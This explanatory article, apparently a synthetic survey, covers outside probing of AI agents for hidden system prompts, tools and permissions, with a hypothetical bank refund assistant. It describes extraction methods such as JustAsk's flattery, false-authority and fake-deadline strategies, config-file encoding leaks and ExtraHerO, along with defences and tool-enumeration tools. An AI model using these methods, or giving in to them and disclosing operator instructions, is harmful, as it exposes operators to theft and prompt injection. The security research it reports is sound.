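# Discovering an AI agent's hidden tools and permissions by outside probing

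## What an outside tester can see of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that an operator has set up to take actions through software as well as reply in text. An agent also includes written instructions, functions that the model can ask other software to run, and rules about who may do what with those functions. Operators usually keep most of this private. Outside probing means working out the unpublished parts by sending the agent messages and watching what happens, without access to its code, its settings or the model's internals.

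Suppose a bank's website has a chat assistant that can look up customers' transactions and refund fees. The bank tells customers about the lookups but not the refunds, because it expects that customers who knew would keep asking for refunds. A tester with an ordinary account wants to find out whether the refund tool exists and, if it does, what it will do for her.

### The parts of the agent

*Agent-Sentry* (2026), a paper on limiting what agents may execute, divides an agent into a language model, a system prompt, tools with plain-language descriptions, and conventional code that carries messages between the model and the tools. The system prompt contains the operator's instructions, which the software places before the user's messages and normally does not show to the user. The bank's system prompt sets the assistant's role and tone, specifies when a fee deserves a refund, and instructs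 the assistant not to bring up refunds until a customer disputes a charge. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, sorted the contents of system prompts into role, formatting, tools, reasoning steps and safety rules. Some of the prompts they collected from commercial services ran to around 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

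A tool is a function that the model can ask the surrounding software to run. For each tool, the model receives a tool definition containing its name, description and parameters. The bank's agent has two tools: `list_transactions`, which takes an account number and a date range, and `issue_refund`, which takes an account number, a charge and an amount. An agent's tool inventory is the full list of tools it can call, including any that load only in some situations.

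The bank's developers can connect the agent to outside tools and data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*), and the version of July 28, 2026 is its largest revision since launch, according to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A program called a server offers the tools. The software around the model, called the client, requests the list of tools from the server, passes their definitions to the model, and sends the server a call whenever the model picks a tool. The customer takes no part in these exchanges. If the tester could connect her own client to the bank's server, she could request the list, but she can't do that through a chat window.

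Model Context Protocol allows a server to return different tool lists to callers with different authorisation, but the list must not vary between connections or as a side effect of earlier requests. This matters for probing because two of the bank's customers could have assistants with different tools even when the system is working correctly. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that applications show users which tools the model can reach, and the bank has ignored this recommendation.

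### One request, step by step

The tester writes that the bank charged her the same $30 late fee twice in March, and asks the assistant to look into it.

The bank's software first assembles the model's input from the system prompt, the tool definitions and the tester's message. She sees only her message. Jawad and Brunel (2026), in *ToolFlood*, note that tool definitions commonly reach the model as structured text in the system prompt, so a leak of the system prompt can also reveal the tool list.

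The model then produces a request to run `list_transactions` on her account for March, but does not run it. In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, base their whole security argument on this separation: a model can interact with the outside world only through software that acts on its output, so the controls belong in that software. *CAGE* (2026) describes the same separation in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the model emits a structured request and the program around it validates the request, checks permissions and calls the tool. Some products, but not all, show a status line at this point, such as "checking your transactions".

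The permission check comes next, and it leaves no trace in the chat if it passes. A permission defines what a given user's session may do with a given tool, on which data and under which conditions. The bank lets a customer's session read that customer's transactions and refund fees of up to $50 that are no more than 90 days old. These rules resemble those in AWS's worked example, which permits refunds under $500 and forbids any refund more than 90 days after the order. In AWS's description, the check takes facts about the user, such as a role, from a login token, and the details of the action from the tool call. The model writes the call, so it can get the amount wrong, but it cannot change the token.

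The tool runs and returns two identical charges dated March 3. The model receives this record, but the tester sees only what the model repeats in its reply. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026), which studies how attackers extract data through an agent's tools, treats the agent's final responses as the attacker's only view of what a tool returned. Errors also reach the tester only through the model's reply. MCP separates protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, from execution errors, such as a bad date or a broken business rule in a call to an existing tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that clients pass execution errors to the model and makes this optional for protocol errors. Telling "no such tool" from "that refund exceeds the limit" would be very useful to the tester, but she can do so only if the model's wording preserves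 the difference.

Once the model has the record, it repeats the cycle. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the cycle as planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the state, until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. This time the model requests `issue_refund` for $30. The charge is recent and small, so the request passes the check and the bank's ledger changes. The model drafts a reply, a filter removes the names of internal tools, and the tester reads that the duplicate charge has been corrected.

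She has one short message and, a day later, a $30 credit on her statement. The credit is much better evidence because she can inspect it without the agent's help. *Agent-Sentry* separates action tools from retrieval tools because action tools have effects an outsider can observe. If the target browses the web or sends email, a tester can direct those effects to a server or mailbox she owns. The credit still doesn't prove that the assistant has a refund tool. A clerk may have issued it in response to a ticket, or a nightly job may reverse duplicate fees for everybody.

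### What the service lets through

Li and colleagues put the tester's position in a formula:

y = f(LLM(x | θ))

Here x is the query, θ is the system prompt, and LLM(x | θ) is everything the model produces in response. The service applies the function f, which they call a projection function, to that output, and the tester observes the result, y. For a plain chatbot, f is the identity, so the user reads everything the model writes. For an agent, f loses information. An agent that operates a graphical interface turns its output into clicks, and a system that answers from retrieved documents may drop its retrieval logs. In the bank's case, f removed two tool requests, a transaction record and the name of the refund tool.

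Li and colleagues ran a pilot to test how much hiding an agent's workings matters. They had a model write its reasoning, then a trace of its tool calls, then a final answer, and a script passed on only the final answer. An existing extraction attack recovered the system prompt less well when the rest was hidden, and the drop was largest in how closely the recovered text matched the original sentence by sentence. Hiding an agent's workings therefore gives its instructions some protection, even when the operator has done nothing else to guard them.

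The formula simplifies in two ways that matter for tools and permissions. It shows one pass through the model, but the refund took three, and the later passes had tool results in their input. It also puts everything hidden into θ. The software that enforces the $50 limit sits outside the model, so the limit may not appear in the system prompt, and a tester who recovered the prompt word for word could still not know about it.

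A refusal is therefore hard to interpret, because different causes can produce the same output y. If the assistant says it cannot help with a refund, the system prompt may instruct it to decline, it may have no refund tool, the permission check may have blocked the call, or a filter may have replaced the reply. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives input and output filters as its example of components that a tester limited to queries cannot study separately from the rest of the system. Timing, token counts and other side channels sometimes help distinguish these causes.

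### Having a tool, calling it and being allowed to use it

"The assistant can issue refunds" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence:

- The agent says it has a refund tool. This is a self-report, and a transcript is enough to establish that the agent made it.
- The operator has defined the tool for the agent. The definition is in the model's input, or in a catalogue from which the software can load it.
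- The agent can call the tool. When the model requests a refund, the function runs.
- The rules authorise this refund, for this user, on this account.

No item on the list guarantees the one below it. Nor does an item guarantee the one above it. For example, the bank's assistant will deny having a tool that it used a minute ago, because its instructions tell it to. Models also claim to have tools they don't have. To settle such cases, a tester needs ground truth, meaning the real prompt or tool list, known independently of anything the agent says.

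Probing from a single account reveals, at best, the tools available to that account. The bank can bar a customer from refunds in two ways, both of which Claude Code supports. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's context, while a rule that denies only certain uses leaves the tool visible and blocks the matching calls. If the bank removes the whole tool, the assistant correctly tells the barred customer that it has no refund tool, even though it has one in other customers' sessions. If the bank blocks only the calls, the assistant may say that it can refund fees, then fail when it tries. AWS's gateway automatically leaves any tool that the current rules would always refuse off the list it gives the agent.

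The bank might also have written its $50 limit only into the system prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions in its own product shape what the model tries but don't change what the software allows. An agent's effective permission is what it can actually do, regardless of its documents or instructions. If the refund function accepts any amount, the assistant's effective permission is to refund any amount, and a sufficiently unusual conversation might lead it to exceed $50.

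With tool retrieval, even the list of tools available to the model can change with the query. Collections of tools have grown from dozens to thousands, according to *Tools Are Not Islands* (2026). Models perform poorly when given thousands of definitions at once. *Multi-Field Tool Retrieval* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a search system that gives the model only the tools most relevant to the task. Jawad and Brunel formalize the common version, where T is the catalogue of tools and q is the user's query. The software converts q and each tool's description into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are close. It scores each tool by its similarity to q and selects the k highest-scoring tools, a set written R_k(q; T). The model then picks a tool from R_k(q; T), or none, so any tool outside that set is effectively unavailable during that step.

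Commercial products now work this way, with different details. Anthropic measured about 72,000 tokens of definitions for a collection of 50-odd tools, compared with about 500 for a search tool alone. In Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the operator can mark up to 10,000 tools as deferred. The model starts with the search tool and any tools the operator has not deferred, writes its own searches, and by default gets up to five matching tools each time. The company's kit for building agents adds a summary of what is available, and according to Anthropic, tools loaded by a search stay in view only until the software condenses the part of the conversation where the agent found them. The agent then has to search again. An honest agent could therefore give three different answers about its tools in one long conversation.

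*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a customer-support agent at a similar bank. The agent has 14 permanent tools and 51 "discoverable" ones, which appear only as function signatures scattered through a library of 698 internal documents. To use a discoverable tool, the agent has to find its signature and then call it by name. If a tester asks at the outset what the agent can do, it can't mention those 51 tools because it hasn't found them yet. At the invented bank, a general question about tools may therefore turn up nothing, while an ordinary complaint about a late fee reveals `issue_refund`.

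Sub-agents can make it unclear which agent a claim is about. A sub-agent is a second agent that does part of a task for the main one. According to Anthropic, each sub-agent in Claude Code has its own system prompt, tools and permissions, and an operator can give it tools that the main conversation lacks. The main agent receives the sub-agent's result but does not see the intermediate tool calls. Suppose the bank had moved refunds to a sub-agent for fee disputes. The assistant in the chat window would say that it cannot issue refunds, which would be true of its own tools, but the $30 would still arrive. A tester who wants to know whether a refund can be issued should therefore test the claim against the whole system.

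A list of an agent's tools can understate what the agent can do if it includes a shell, a tool that runs typed commands on a computer and can therefore run thousands of programs. Anthropic warns that restricting Claude Code's web-fetching tool to approved sites does not restrict its network access if the shell remains available, because ordinary command-line programs can fetch any address. Blocking particular commands does not solve this, since the same program may still run if the command is written differently. For a firm boundary, Anthropic recommends sandboxing, which limits what the commands can reach. An assistant with a shell on the bank's internal network and a password for the ledger can refund a fee without a refund tool, yet its tool list would show only the shell and would probably reassure a reader.

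### Kinds of access, and who does the probing

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access to an AI system. The table applies their definitions to the bank.

| Access | What the tester gets | What that means at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | She can send inputs and observe outputs, and nothing more | She chats, reads the replies and checks her statement |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens | She might see that the model came close to requesting a refund and did not |
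| White-box | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and internal activity, and the ability to fine-tune it | She can take the model apart or train it further, without learning the bank's refund rules |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, configuration, logs and the results of internal tests | She reads the system prompt, both tool definitions and the $50 limit |

White-box access is the most complete of these for many questions about a model, but it helps less with finding hidden tools and permissions. The bank may well rent a general-purpose model that many other firms also use, in which case the refund function is recorded in the bank's configuration and not in the model's weights. Casper and colleagues argue that serious audits need both white-box and outside-the-box access.

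Attackers, customers, researchers and auditors have different reasons for probing an agent with only black-box access. Attackers want to copy a service cheaply or prepare a further attack, and Li and colleagues count an extracted prompt as more valuable the more it helps with prompt injection, in which planted text hijacks an agent's task. Customers include firms that are about to connect a supplier's agent to their own records and want to know beforehand what it can do there. Researchers often build the agent themselves so that they know the correct answers and can score a probing method against them. Auditors carry out structured evaluations to find risks and make systems more transparent, and Casper and colleagues report that, as of January 2024, outside audits of leading proprietary systems had relied mainly on queries. The messages these groups send can look identical, but the groups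 need very different standards of proof. An attacker seeking a refund can try fifty phrasings and needs only one to work, whereas an auditor who reports that the assistant cannot issue refunds is making a claim about every customer, every phrasing and every tool that might load later.

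## Recovering the system prompt

With the bank's system prompt, the tester could learn much of what she wants to know, including why the assistant never mentions refunds. She can try to extract it through the chat window, but results described as "recovering" a prompt vary widely in strength.

### Text, meaning and behaviour

She might recover the text word for word. She might recover its meaning, in a paraphrase that keeps every rule. Or she might recover only the behaviour, by writing a prompt of her own that makes a model answer as the bank's assistant does. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, define the attacker's goal in terms of both wording and behaviour:

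P̂ = argmax_P { sim(P, P\*) : sim(M(P, x), M(P\*, x)) > τ for all x in X_test }

P\* is the hidden prompt, M(P, x) is the model's reply to message x under prompt P, sim is a similarity score and τ is a threshold. The attacker wants the prompt closest to P\* among all those whose replies stay close to the real ones on every test message. Since she doesn't have P\*, she can check only the replies, and she can miss any rule that her test messages don't trigger. For example, if she never sends a message disputing a charge, a candidate prompt with no refund rule will pass.

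An attack that fails to recover a system prompt's text can still recover its meaning. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, scored the same attacks on both. They counted the text as recovered if the reply reproduced more than 90% of the prompt's words in order, and the meaning as recovered if a second language model judged the reply to be a paraphrase. They tried 22 politely worded requests on GPT-5-mini running 30 application-style prompts with no defence. On average, the requests recovered the text 0% of the time and the meaning 54% of the time.

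### Why models disclose their instructions

Training rewards a model for following requests, and asking for the system prompt is another request. Jawad and Brunel describe a "do not reveal" line as a conflict between the operator's rule and the user's command, which attackers have become good at winning. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adopts an older account of why safety training fails. In that account, helpfulness conflicts with confidentiality, so persuasion can lead the model to comply. The model also learns to refuse requests in familiar forms, but may not refuse them in unfamiliar ones.

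Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, tested whether models that refuse direct requests for secrets in their system prompts also refuse when the request is framed as a formatting job. They wrote 80 system prompts containing invented secrets and kept the 46 that models protected when asked directly. When asked to put the same material into a common configuration-file format, the seven models leaked it between 50% and 96% of the time, compared with 0% to 20% for Morse code. The configuration-file requests probably worked because they look like routine work, since Morse code disguises the text more but leaked less.

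These rates count any fragment or paraphrase as a leak, so 96% is not a rate of full recovery. The rates for three of the models are out of 29, 30 and 34, not 46, which suggests that fewer prompts passed the direct-request check for those models. Sahu and colleagues also noticed that adding a single word to a request could change its success rate substantially, so a tester whose request fails has learned little about whether a slightly different one would work.

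### Direct requests and reconstruction

The earliest system prompts were recovered with simple queries. Jawad and Brunel recount that people obtained the instructions of Microsoft's Bing Chat this way in early 2023. Researchers then collected and automated such requests. Raccoon, a benchmark from 2024, sorts hand-written requests into 14 types. PLeak, from the same year, automatically optimises the wording of a request on a stand-in model that the attacker controls, then sends it to the real target.

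Other methods infer the prompt from a service's ordinary replies instead of asking for it. Output2prompt, also from 2024, trains a model to reconstruct the prompt that probably produced a set of replies. PRSA (2025) first sorts the service into a category, then tries to match its tone and style. These methods are attractive because the target has no reason to refuse an innocent question, but they recover very little of a modern prompt. Li and colleagues tested output2prompt on 150 system prompts, and it recovered an average of 0.34% of the prompts' key terms. For a warehouse stock assistant, PRSA produced a fill-in-the-blanks request for lists about an unnamed bot. Replies to general questions reveal a service's subject and manner, but not the rules that those questions don't trigger.

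(A tester who already holds a candidate text has an easier problem, since statistical tests can check whether that text is in use.)

### JustAsk: adaptive search over many turns

Zheng and colleagues started by asking Claude Code for its own system prompt and those of its sub-agents. It gave its own immediately, but the sub-agents refused until the researchers had Claude Code use an extraction strategy on them. The five prompts totaled 6,973 tokens. JustAsk, published in January 2026, turns this into a procedure in which a coding agent questions another model, studies the reply and chooses what to try next.

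The agent has 28 hand-written strategies, which stay fixed during a run. Fourteen use a single message. Some of these change the form of the request by asking for a translation, a structured file or the completion of a fragment. Others try to persuade the model by claiming authority, setting a false deadline, flattering it or inviting it to reflect on its own guidelines. The other fourteen take several turns. The agent may start with a small request and enlarge it, start with an excessive request and then ask for less, misstate the prompt so that the model corrects it, or do unrelated work with the model first.

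To choose among strategies, the agent uses a standard formula for trading off what has worked against what it has hardly tried (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound"):

UCB(s) = r̄_s + c√(ln N / n_s)

Here r̄_s is the success rate of strategy s so far, n_s is the number of times the agent has tried it, N is the total number of attempts, and c sets how much weight uncertainty gets. Zheng and colleagues set c to √2. Suppose that after ten attempts the agent has used flattery six times, with three partial successes, and translation once, with none. Flattery scores 0.5 + 1.41 × √(2.30/6), or about 1.38. Translation scores 0 + 1.41 × √2.30, or about 2.15, so the agent tries translation again.

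The limit of 20 attempts per target does not fit the formula well. An untried strategy has n_s = 0 and so, by the usual convention, an unlimited bonus. An agent that followed the formula strictly would therefore use all 20 attempts on different strategies and leave eight untried. The published logs show repeated strategies, so the coding agent's own reasoning presumably determines some of the choices.

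Choosing strategies adaptively seems to help once the agent has made a few attempts. With a known prompt installed on Claude Sonnet 4, a plain request recovered text with a similarity of 0.80 to the real prompt, however many times the agent repeated it. JustAsk scored 0.756 with three attempts, worse than the plain request, then 0.867 with five and 0.889 with ten. Random choice among the same strategies needed ten attempts to reach 0.867. In a separate comparison on six models, the full procedure beat an unguided agent on five and did slightly worse on Mistral Large.

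### The claim of 41 out of 41

JustAsk succeeded on all 41 commercial models tested. Zheng and colleagues reached these models through OpenRouter, a reseller that offers many companies' models through one interface. A single invitation to reflect was enough for 33 of them. The 12 models with unpublished weights took an average of 4.8 turns, compared with 1.3 for the six community fine-tunes.

The researchers had no ground truth for most of these models, so they judged success by whether a model's answers agreed with each other. They compared two answers obtained with the same strategy, compared answers obtained with different strategies, and counted an extraction as successful if the two similarity scores averaged at least 0.7. At a threshold of 0.80 the success rate falls to 73.2%, and at 0.85 to 46.3%. The researchers acknowledge in the limitations section that the score measures agreement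 and not accuracy. The scores themselves are also in some doubt, because according to the caption to the full results, same-strategy scores exist for only two models and cross-strategy scores for 32, yet the table lists both for all 41.

An appendix gives an example of a high-confidence success, a pair of answers that scores 0.891. In one answer, a model describes itself as an assistant, made by a certain company, that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest and declines harmful requests. The other answer says the same thing in different words. Most assistants trained in recent years would describe themselves like this with or without a system prompt, so the agreement is poor evidence of one. StepFun's Step3 also passed, with a score of 0.77, even though it named three different companies as its developer over five strategies.

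It isn't clear that most of these endpoints had a hidden prompt. A developer who rents a model through such an interface normally writes the system prompt herself, and if she leaves it blank there may be nothing to extract. Zheng and colleagues don't report checking for this. Grok 4.1 Fast evidently did have a hidden prompt, because it returned policy text that included markup tags. That was the only verbatim recovery, 2% of the total. Another 29% were paraphrases with specific rules, and 68% contained only a basic identity and generic guidelines. Claude Opus 4.5 replied that it had no verbatim document, which would have been correct if its prompt was blank, but the agent continued probing and the study counted the result as a success.

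Eleven models (26.8%) named the wrong developer. A prompt written by the vendor would probably have named the vendor correctly, so these answers look more like traces of training data, as Zheng and colleagues also conclude. The researchers cite the structure of the recovered texts as further support, stating that 91% contain explicit priority rules, but their results table marks a priority hierarchy for only 12 of the 41 models. For the generic 68%, the experiment seems mostly to have recorded how models describe themselves.

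### Checks against the real prompt

Zheng and colleagues also have results that don't depend on agreement. They compared the prompt JustAsk recovered for Explore, a file-searching sub-agent of Claude Code, with a copy others obtained by decompiling the software, and found a similarity of 0.94. For Grok 4.1 Fast, they compared the recovered prompt with the one its developer, xAI, publishes on GitHub, and found a similarity of 0.89. These are strong results, but both systems disclosed readily.

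Results were weaker on five production assistants, where JustAsk averaged 0.703 with 15 attempts each. Google's Gemini CLI scored 0.872, while Codex CLI, Perplexity Sonar, Copilot CLI and Cursor's agent scored between 0.62 and 0.68. Raccoon's fixed requests averaged 0.606, PLeak 0.503 and output2prompt 0.420. Only Gemini CLI and Codex CLI have open source code from which to take the true prompt. The paper does not explain what reference text it used for the other three, so their scores deserve less weight.

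Newer methods don't always do better, either. In a test with a known prompt of 1,168 tokens and three attempts, Raccoon scored 0.950 on DeepSeek V3 and 0.941 on Gemini Flash, while JustAsk scored 0.752 and 0.812. JustAsk scored higher only on GPT-4o, by 0.727 to 0.701. A tester who can send only three messages to a lightly guarded service would do better with Raccoon's older catalogue.

Zheng and colleagues defend their agreement score by reporting a correlation of 0.94 between agreement and similarity to the true prompt as a conversation goes on. This is useful evidence that agreement tracks accuracy where a prompt exists. It doesn't help with an endpoint that may have no prompt, because similarity to a true prompt can't be measured if there isn't one.

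Published prompts are the most convenient texts to check a recovered prompt against, but the operator may have changed the live version since publication. The model may also have seen the published text in training, in which case it could recite the text without reading it from its instructions. Researchers can avoid the first problem by installing a prompt themselves, and the second by writing a new one. Li and colleagues installed all 150 of their prompts on GPT-4o. Some came from public collections of leaked prompts, but it didn't matter whether the leaks were authentic, because the researchers knew exactly what text the model was running.

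### What a similarity score hides

Every number so far depends on a measure of how similar two texts are, and Li and colleagues show how such a measure can mislead. Their original instruction tells an agent to open the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. One supposed recovery keeps almost all of the wording but tells the agent to refuse each of these steps. Another gives the correct task in different words, laid out in markup tags. On BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases two texts share, the reversed instruction scores 59.11 out of 100 and the correct one scores 2.54.

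The arithmetic is easiest to follow with ROUGE-L, a related measure. It takes the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, doubles its length, and divides by the combined length of the two texts. Counting "user's" as two words, the original has 22 words and the reversal has 28. They share 21 in order, since the reversal drops only "should". The reversal therefore scores 2 × 21 / (22 + 28), or 84%, even though it means the opposite of the original, while the correct paraphrase scores 27%.

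Li and colleagues prefer two other measures. One compares whole texts by their embeddings, as Zheng and colleagues do. The other, structural keyword matching, uses a language model to pick out the names, tools, terms and constraints in the true prompt, then counts the share that appear in the recovered text. Keyword matching separates good recoveries from poor ones more clearly, as the warehouse assistant shows. A near-complete reconstruction of its prompt scored 85.24 on whole-text similarity and 100 on keywords. A different attack recovered only the assistant's standard report form, with every field empty and a note that it lacked the information requested. That result scored 82.91 on whole-text similarity but 42.85 on keywords.

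Despite its perfect keyword score, the reconstruction lists monitoring supplier reliability and regulatory compliance among the assistant's duties, though neither is in the real prompt. The score counts only recovered content, so invented duties don't lower it. A few such errors may not matter to an attacker, but an auditor who reported them would be wrong about the system.

This also bears on JustAsk's threshold of 0.7, which Zheng and colleagues chose by looking at scores from successful and failed attempts. They don't report a score for two unrelated prompts. In Li and colleagues' tests on agents, recovered texts that contained none of the true keywords scored between about 53 and 74 out of 100 on whole-text similarity. The two teams used different embedding models, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, without a score for unrelated prompts, it is hard to know how much of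 a 0.7 reflects a real recovery.

### Longer prompts and agents that only act

Li and colleagues built their own attack, ExtraHerO (2026), because older ones did badly on complex prompts. Their 150 test prompts come in five levels of complexity. The simplest prompts set a persona in about 100 tokens. The next three levels add, in turn, output formats or tools (about 250 tokens), multi-step logic (about 500) and defences (about 600). The top level consists of much longer prompts collected from commercial services. An existing attack did worse at each successive level on all five of their accuracy measures.

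ExtraHerO extracts the system prompt by filling in a template of the usual parts of an agent's prompt: role, task, input format, workflow, output format, tools and constraints. One model sends a query. A second model reads the reply, updates the draft and notes what is still missing, which guides the next query. The attack works through the parts in turn, using the text it has already recovered as context to make later questions seem natural.

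A third component detects wasted effort. It tracks the share of new words in each draft and the similarity between successive notes. If the notes stay similar and few new words appear, the attack stops probing that part. If the notes stay similar but many new words appear, it restarts from another angle, on the assumption that the model is making things up. This is a sensible precaution, but it relies on the pattern of the answers and doesn't check whether they are true.

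On chatbots, ExtraHerO averaged 75.07 for whole-text similarity, compared with 62.57 for the best earlier method, and it recovered 30.89% of keywords, compared with 19.96%. The results varied widely between prompts.

The harder test involved six agents that operate a phone, a browser or a desktop computer through its screen. Hiding intermediate output had already weakened extraction in the pilot experiment with chatbots. These agents also turned their output into clicks and keystrokes. The researchers placed their questions as visible text on a web page and had the agent type its answers into a field, so it could still reveal text, but only as part of an action.

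| Agent | Platform | Similarity, best earlier method | Similarity, ExtraHerO | Keywords, best earlier method | Keywords, ExtraHerO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | Phone | 74.38 | 82.49 | 0.00 | 76.92 |
| AppAgent | Phone | 65.41 | 82.50 | 6.67 | 33.33 |
| BrowserUse | Web | 71.58 | 86.19 | 26.67 | 26.67 |
| SeeAct | Web | 68.43 | 77.98 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| Agent-S | Desktop | 63.78 | 86.80 | 8.70 | 34.62 |
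| UFO | Desktop | 72.59 | 79.32 | 3.33 | 17.07 |

Judging by the keyword columns, ExtraHerO appears to have recovered most of one prompt, between a sixth and a third of four others, and almost nothing specific from SeeAct, though recovery looks fairly complete for every prompt in the similarity columns. Li and colleagues attribute the SeeAct result to its very wordy tool descriptions, which contain far more text than a compact reconstruction. All of these results are for GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026, so the rates may not carry over to current agents.

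Li and colleagues also tested whether a recovered prompt helps with a later attack. Prompt injection succeeded against the chatbots 13.33% of the time without an extracted prompt and 76.67% of the time with one extracted by ExtraHerO. However, even output2prompt's nearly empty reconstructions raised the rate to 40.67%. The injected message was worded differently with and without an extracted prompt, so some of the gain probably came from the wording rather than from what the attackers had learned about the target.

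### How well defences work

The simplest defence is a sentence in the prompt that forbids disclosure. Zheng and colleagues tested one on four models and found that it cut the average similarity between the extracted and true prompts by 6.0%, from 0.719 to 0.676, although similarity rose slightly on Claude Opus 4.5. A much longer instruction, which described known attack strategies and how to respond to them, cut the average by 18.4%, to 0.587.

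Zheng and colleagues built their test prompts from the earlier extractions, so each model's "secret" prompt resembled the way that model tends to describe itself. A model might have scored well by giving its usual description without leaking anything, so the remaining 0.587 doesn't measure the share of the prompt that leaked.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that whole-text similarity understates the effect of a simple prohibition. Adding one cut ExtraHerO's similarity by about a tenth, from 81.41 to 72.64, but cut its keyword score from 49.90 to 14.60. The attack still produced roughly the right kind of text, without most of the specifics. Li and colleagues had not designed ExtraHerO to get around defences, so an attack built for that purpose might be less affected.

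An optimised defensive paragraph can protect a system prompt better than a fixed prohibition. Jawad and Brunel had a language model write protective paragraphs to append to a prompt, test each against 50 attacks, and improve on the best over ten rounds. The search penalised any paragraph that made the assistant noticeably worse at its normal job. The researchers then tested the best paragraphs on attacks the search had not used. For GPT-4.1-mini with application-style prompts, Raccoon's requests recovered the prompt's meaning 59% of the time with no defence, 51% with a fixed prohibition and 5% with the optimised paragraph.

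They also tested a filter that blocks any reply containing five consecutive words of the prompt. With the filter, the same attacks succeeded only 3% of the time, but this rose to 48% when the attacker asked for the answer in another language. With the optimised paragraph, only 6% of such requests succeeded.

Those percentages are averages over many requests, so a 5% average can still leave a prompt exposed to someone who tries many of them. Jawad and Brunel did not test multi-turn conversations, which JustAsk needed for its most resistant targets.

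Sahu and colleagues tried a simpler defense, using a reasoning model to rewrite each prompt once and turn a loose request for secrecy into explicit rules that override formatting requests. Leakage through the configuration-file format fell from 61% to 4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 96% to 63% on GPT-4.1-mini and from 89% to 54% on Llama 3 8B. How well a given wording protects the prompt depends heavily on the model.

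These defences work against auditors as well as thieves. The tester at the bank may get a vague answer because the prompt contains little or because an effective protective paragraph prevents disclosure, and she may not be able to tell which from the chat alone.

### If the prompt should hold no secrets

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that ranks software security risks, advises in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control. It should not contain passwords or rules that the surrounding software ought to enforce. One of OWASP's examples is a banking chatbot whose prompt contains a $5,000 daily transaction limit. If only the prompt enforces the limit, the bank has a serious problem even if nobody ever extracts the text.

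This is right about where the security flaw lies, but attackers still gain from knowing which requests an agent refuses and which tools it has. OWASP (2026) issued a new edition of its list on August 3. According to Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, the entry on system prompts has grown into one called Hidden Context Exposure, which also covers tool definitions, user roles and permission models. Meiri works for Akamai, which sells a product against this kind of probing and so has an interest in the threat being taken seriously.

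An auditor or customer, by contrast, wants the prompt as evidence of what the operator told the agent to do. The bank's instruction to stay silent about refunds is not a password, so the bank could follow OWASP's advice fully and still leave it in the prompt. OWASP also expects users to work out many of a prompt's restrictions by using the application, without seeing the wording. The tester might discover the silence about refunds this way, by comparing what the assistant volunteers with what it does when she disputes a charge.

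She would be less likely to recover the $50 limit, because OWASP advises operators to keep roles and permission structures in systems the model cannot directly access.

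## Listing the tools an agent can call

Even an exact copy of the system prompt can leave out tools, because some agents load tool definitions only when a task requires them. A tester who wants a complete inventory of the bank assistant's tools and their parameters therefore has to ask about the tools directly.

Showing that a list of tools is complete is much harder than showing that one tool exists. A tester can show that an assistant can refund fees by getting one refund and ruling out a clerk or a nightly job as the cause, but to show that her list is complete, she has to rule out every tool she hasn't thought of. If she has found two of three tools, nothing in the chat will indicate that one is missing.

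### Asking in two stages

A tester can ask first about the agent's broad abilities, then about the functions behind each one. The bank's assistant might say that it can review transactions and help with fees. The tester then asks which functions it uses for fees and what information each one needs and returns. "Help with fees" could include issuing refunds, so the follow-up might reveal a refund tool she would not have known to ask about.

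This method also suits agents that search for tools while they work. For its tool search, Anthropic advises operators to describe the available categories of tools in the system prompt. The agent can then name a category before loading any of its tools, and a follow-up question gives it a reason to search. The search covers the names and descriptions of tools and their arguments. If nothing matches the search terms, the model gets an empty list rather than an error, so it may honestly tell the tester that it has no such tool.

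Michael Samson's open-source program Agent Interrogator automates the two stages. He introduced it in *Interrogators* (2025), from the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. A language model analyses the target agent's replies and adapts the next questions, for a number of cycles the tester sets in advance. According to the documentation for *Agent Interrogator*, the resulting profile lists each function's parameters, their types and default values, and whether they are required.

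### Twenty runs on three test agents

Samson tried the program on three versions of Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent, a deliberately insecure open-source banking assistant. He ran it 20 times on each version, with GPT-4.1 as the questioning model.

| Test agent | Its tools | Result over 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Two functions | Found each function in 19 runs (95%) |
| Extended | The same functions, plus Gmail tools from an MCP server | Found the first nine functions in all 20 runs, but three later ones in 15, 11 and 9 runs (75%, 55% and 45%) |
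| Control | None | Reported no tools in any run |

The Gmail results show why a tester should ask about tools even if she already has the system prompt. According to the SANS Institute, the extended agent's built-in prompts did not document the Gmail tools. A tester who had recovered only the prompts would have missed these tools, but the model could describe them, presumably from the definitions the MCP server supplied.

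The two 95% figures for the baseline agent come from a single run that missed both functions. Samson attributes the failure to a transient error. If each function had an independent 5% chance of being missed, only about one run in 400 would miss both. Failures can evidently affect a whole run at once, which matters when a tester calculates how many runs she needs.

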